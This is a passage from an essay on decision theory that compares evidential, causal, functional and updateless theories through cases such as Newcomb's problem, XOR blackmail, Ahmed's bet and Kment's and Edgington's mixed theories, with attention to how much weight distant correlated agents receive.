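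Her best answer is probably to choose a policy before any letter arrives. A policy of refusing costs $990 less on average, and EDT recommends it when she is choosing between policies. But she has then given up ordinary EDT, which evaluates the act given everything she knows.

People who think XOR blackmail refutes EDT can still accept some acausal reasoning by adopting FDT. The blackmail letter makes the recipient's payment evidence about termites, which nobody decides, whereas ECL relies on evidence about what similar agents decide.

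### Mixing causal and evidential reasoning

CDT also has difficult cases, and some philosophers have responded with theories that combine it with EDT. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, begins with a bet that Ahmed devised. An agent who is certain that the past and the laws of nature determine everything must choose whether to raise her arm. Let P be the claim that the past and the laws determined that she would not raise it.

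| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Do not raise arm | $1 | −$10 |

She can't affect the past or the laws, and raising her arm pays $9 more whether P is true or false, so standard CDT recommends raising it. But if she raises it, P is false and she loses $1, whereas if she keeps it down, P is true and she wins $1. Kment agrees with Ahmed that she should keep her arm down.

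His explanation is that a rational agent holds fixed all the facts that her decision doesn't causally affect, and never considers a situation that those facts make impossible. If they already determine what she does, she should evaluate her options as EDT does. If they don't, she should do so as CDT does. If she is unsure, she takes a weighted average for each act A:

U(A) = w × (value of A under EDT, if her choice is determined) + (1 − w) × (value of A under CDT, if it is not)

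Here w is her credence that her choice is determined, given that A is possible. Suppose she gives determinism a credence of 0.5 and thinks that, if it is true, she is equally likely to be determined to take one box or both. When she evaluates taking one box, she sets aside the 0.25 chance that she is determined to take both. That leaves 0.25 for being determined to take one and 0.5 for not being determined, so w is 0.25/0.75 = 1/3. By symmetry, w is also 1/3 when she evaluates taking both.

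In Moral Newcomb, if the predictor is equally accurate either way, the case for taking one box is 1/3 × 8.8 = 2.93 lives and the case for taking both is 2/3 × 1 = 0.67. She should therefore take one box, as she should whenever her credence in determinism is above about 19 percent. With distant agents and a net correlation of 100, the required credence falls to about 0.2 percent. This is the same calculation as in the Wager, but with doubts about physics instead of doubts about decision theory, so she doesn't need a further theory about how to hedge.

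The theory implies that a deterministic program playing against its own copy should cooperate, which is an attractive answer. Its implications for people are harder to accept. A distant agent who matched a person's choices 99 percent of the time would get almost full weight in her decision if her brain had no randomness, but no weight if a little randomness meant that nothing determined her choice. Some philosophers will also object that taking both boxes should be right however the universe works. Kment answers that the dominance argument for two-boxing needs a restriction, because it leads to the wrong choice in Ahmed's bet.

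Edgington's theory is a different compromise, which Mohajeri calls conditional causal decision theory. For each possible outcome, an agent asks how likely her act is to cause it, assuming she performs the act. The theory was supposed to recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the gene case, while avoiding some known counterexamples to CDT.

Mohajeri argues that it gives the same results as EDT. One possible outcome of smoking is "a short life with the pleasure of smoking". Smoking causes the pleasure but not the short life, so it helps to bring about the outcome as a whole. The probability that smoking causes this outcome is therefore 0.6, the same figure EDT uses, and the totals are again 5 for smoking and 8 for not smoking.

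Edgington got 11 for smoking and 0 for quitting by considering only whether smoking causes a short life and whether quitting causes a long one. Mohajeri replies that this choice is arbitrary, since smoking scores 1 instead of 11 when the question is whether it causes a long life. Edgington told him by email that her calculation was not a proper way of averaging the outcomes.

One might question whether causing part of an outcome means causing all of it. Someone who switches on a lamp during an eclipse doesn't seem to cause "the lamp is on and the moon hides the sun". But Mohajeri's second argument doesn't need this assumption. An act can cause an outcome only if the outcome happens, so the causal probabilities can't exceed the ordinary conditional ones. If any is lower, they add up to less than 1 and no longer give a weighted average.

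If Mohajeri is right, Edgington's theory gives distant agents as much weight as EDT does. A version repaired to work as she intended would give them no weight, because nothing an altruist does causes their choices.

### The case for functional and updateless theories

The main attraction of FDT is that it gives the answers many people want in all the standard cases.

| Case | CDT | Plain EDT | FDT |
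|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Both boxes | One box | One box |
| Dilemma with a twin | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Smoking gene | Smoke | Do not smoke | Smoke |
| John and the red light | Do not pay | Pay | Do not pay |
| XOR blackmail | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |

Another advantage of updateless theories is that their followers don't have to protect themselves from their own later choices. Isaacs and Levinstein describe a Newcomb problem in which the experimenters will reveal what is in the opaque box unless the agent pays them $1. A follower of EDT knows that if she sees the contents, she will take both boxes, and that a good predictor will therefore have left the opaque box empty, so she pays. An updateless agent doesn't pay, because she would take only the opaque box even after seeing what is in it.

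However, giving the desired answers in a few cases is weak support for the theories, since people designed them with such cases in mind. The theories also rely on three notions that nobody has yet made precise.

Yudkowsky and Soares use the term "subjunctive dependence" for the link between two systems whose behaviour depends on the same computation. But almost any two decision-makers compute the same thing on a loose enough description and different things on a strict one. Suppose that 1,000 distant agents follow an altruist's steps exactly, while a million follow the same outline but round numbers or break ties differently. If all of them are Good Twins and FDT counts each one fully, K is 1,000 on the strict description and at least a million on the loose one. The Wager needed a K of about 1,135 at a credence of 0.01 percent in the acausal theory, so what she should do depends on which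 description is used. CDT doesn't require choosing a description, and EDT instead uses a credence about what each agent will do.

FDT tells an agent to imagine each possible output of her procedure, but as we saw earlier, it is contradictory to suppose that a fixed calculation had given a different result. Suppose two identical programs play the prisoner's dilemma and both defect. Supporters of FDT want to say that if one program had cooperated, its copy would have cooperated too. But in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, so one can equally well prove that the copy would still have defected. FDT needs a rule for choosing between these claims, and its supporters have not agreed on one.

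CDT has a milder version of this problem. If the universe is deterministic and an agent keeps her arm down, supposing that she raises it conflicts with the past or the laws of nature. Causal decision theorists usually imagine a small violation of the laws just before the act, which leads them to the losing side of Ahmed's bet. Their problem is milder because a world with slightly different laws is at least possible, unlike a world where 2 + 2 = 5.

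**Choosing a policy in advance.** An updateless agent picks the policy that looks best from some earlier point, so the theory needs a rule for how early that point should be. Suppose both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent, and the predictor puts $1 million in the larger one only if it expects the agent to take that box alone whatever she sees. The predictor is right 99 percent of the time. In advance, always taking only the larger box has an expected value of $990,000, and always taking both has an expected value of $11,000. Now suppose the agent has adopted the first policy and finds the larger box empty. She knows the predictor has made a mistake, but her policy still requires her to leave the $1,000 in the smaller box. Weatherson considers cases like this, where the agent knows the predictor was wrong, an independent reason to reject such theories. Their supporters reply that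 a policy should be judged by its results across all the situations it covers.

Theorists also disagree about the starting point. Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory tells an agent to follow the plan she would have wanted to bind herself to at the beginning of her life. A follower of causal decision theory who could rewrite her decision rule would start from the moment of rewriting. In Newcomb's problem, she would then take one box if the predictor examined her after the rewrite, and otherwise both.

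The difference affects how much weight distant agents receive. A follower of CDT who rewrote her rule today would still ignore them, because they will never examine her. An updateless agent who chose as if she knew nothing about her own situation would give them a great deal of weight. But if she also set aside her knowledge of what she values, she would have no reason to favour Good Twins over Evil Twins, and she would need a way to weigh their values against each other before she could choose a policy.
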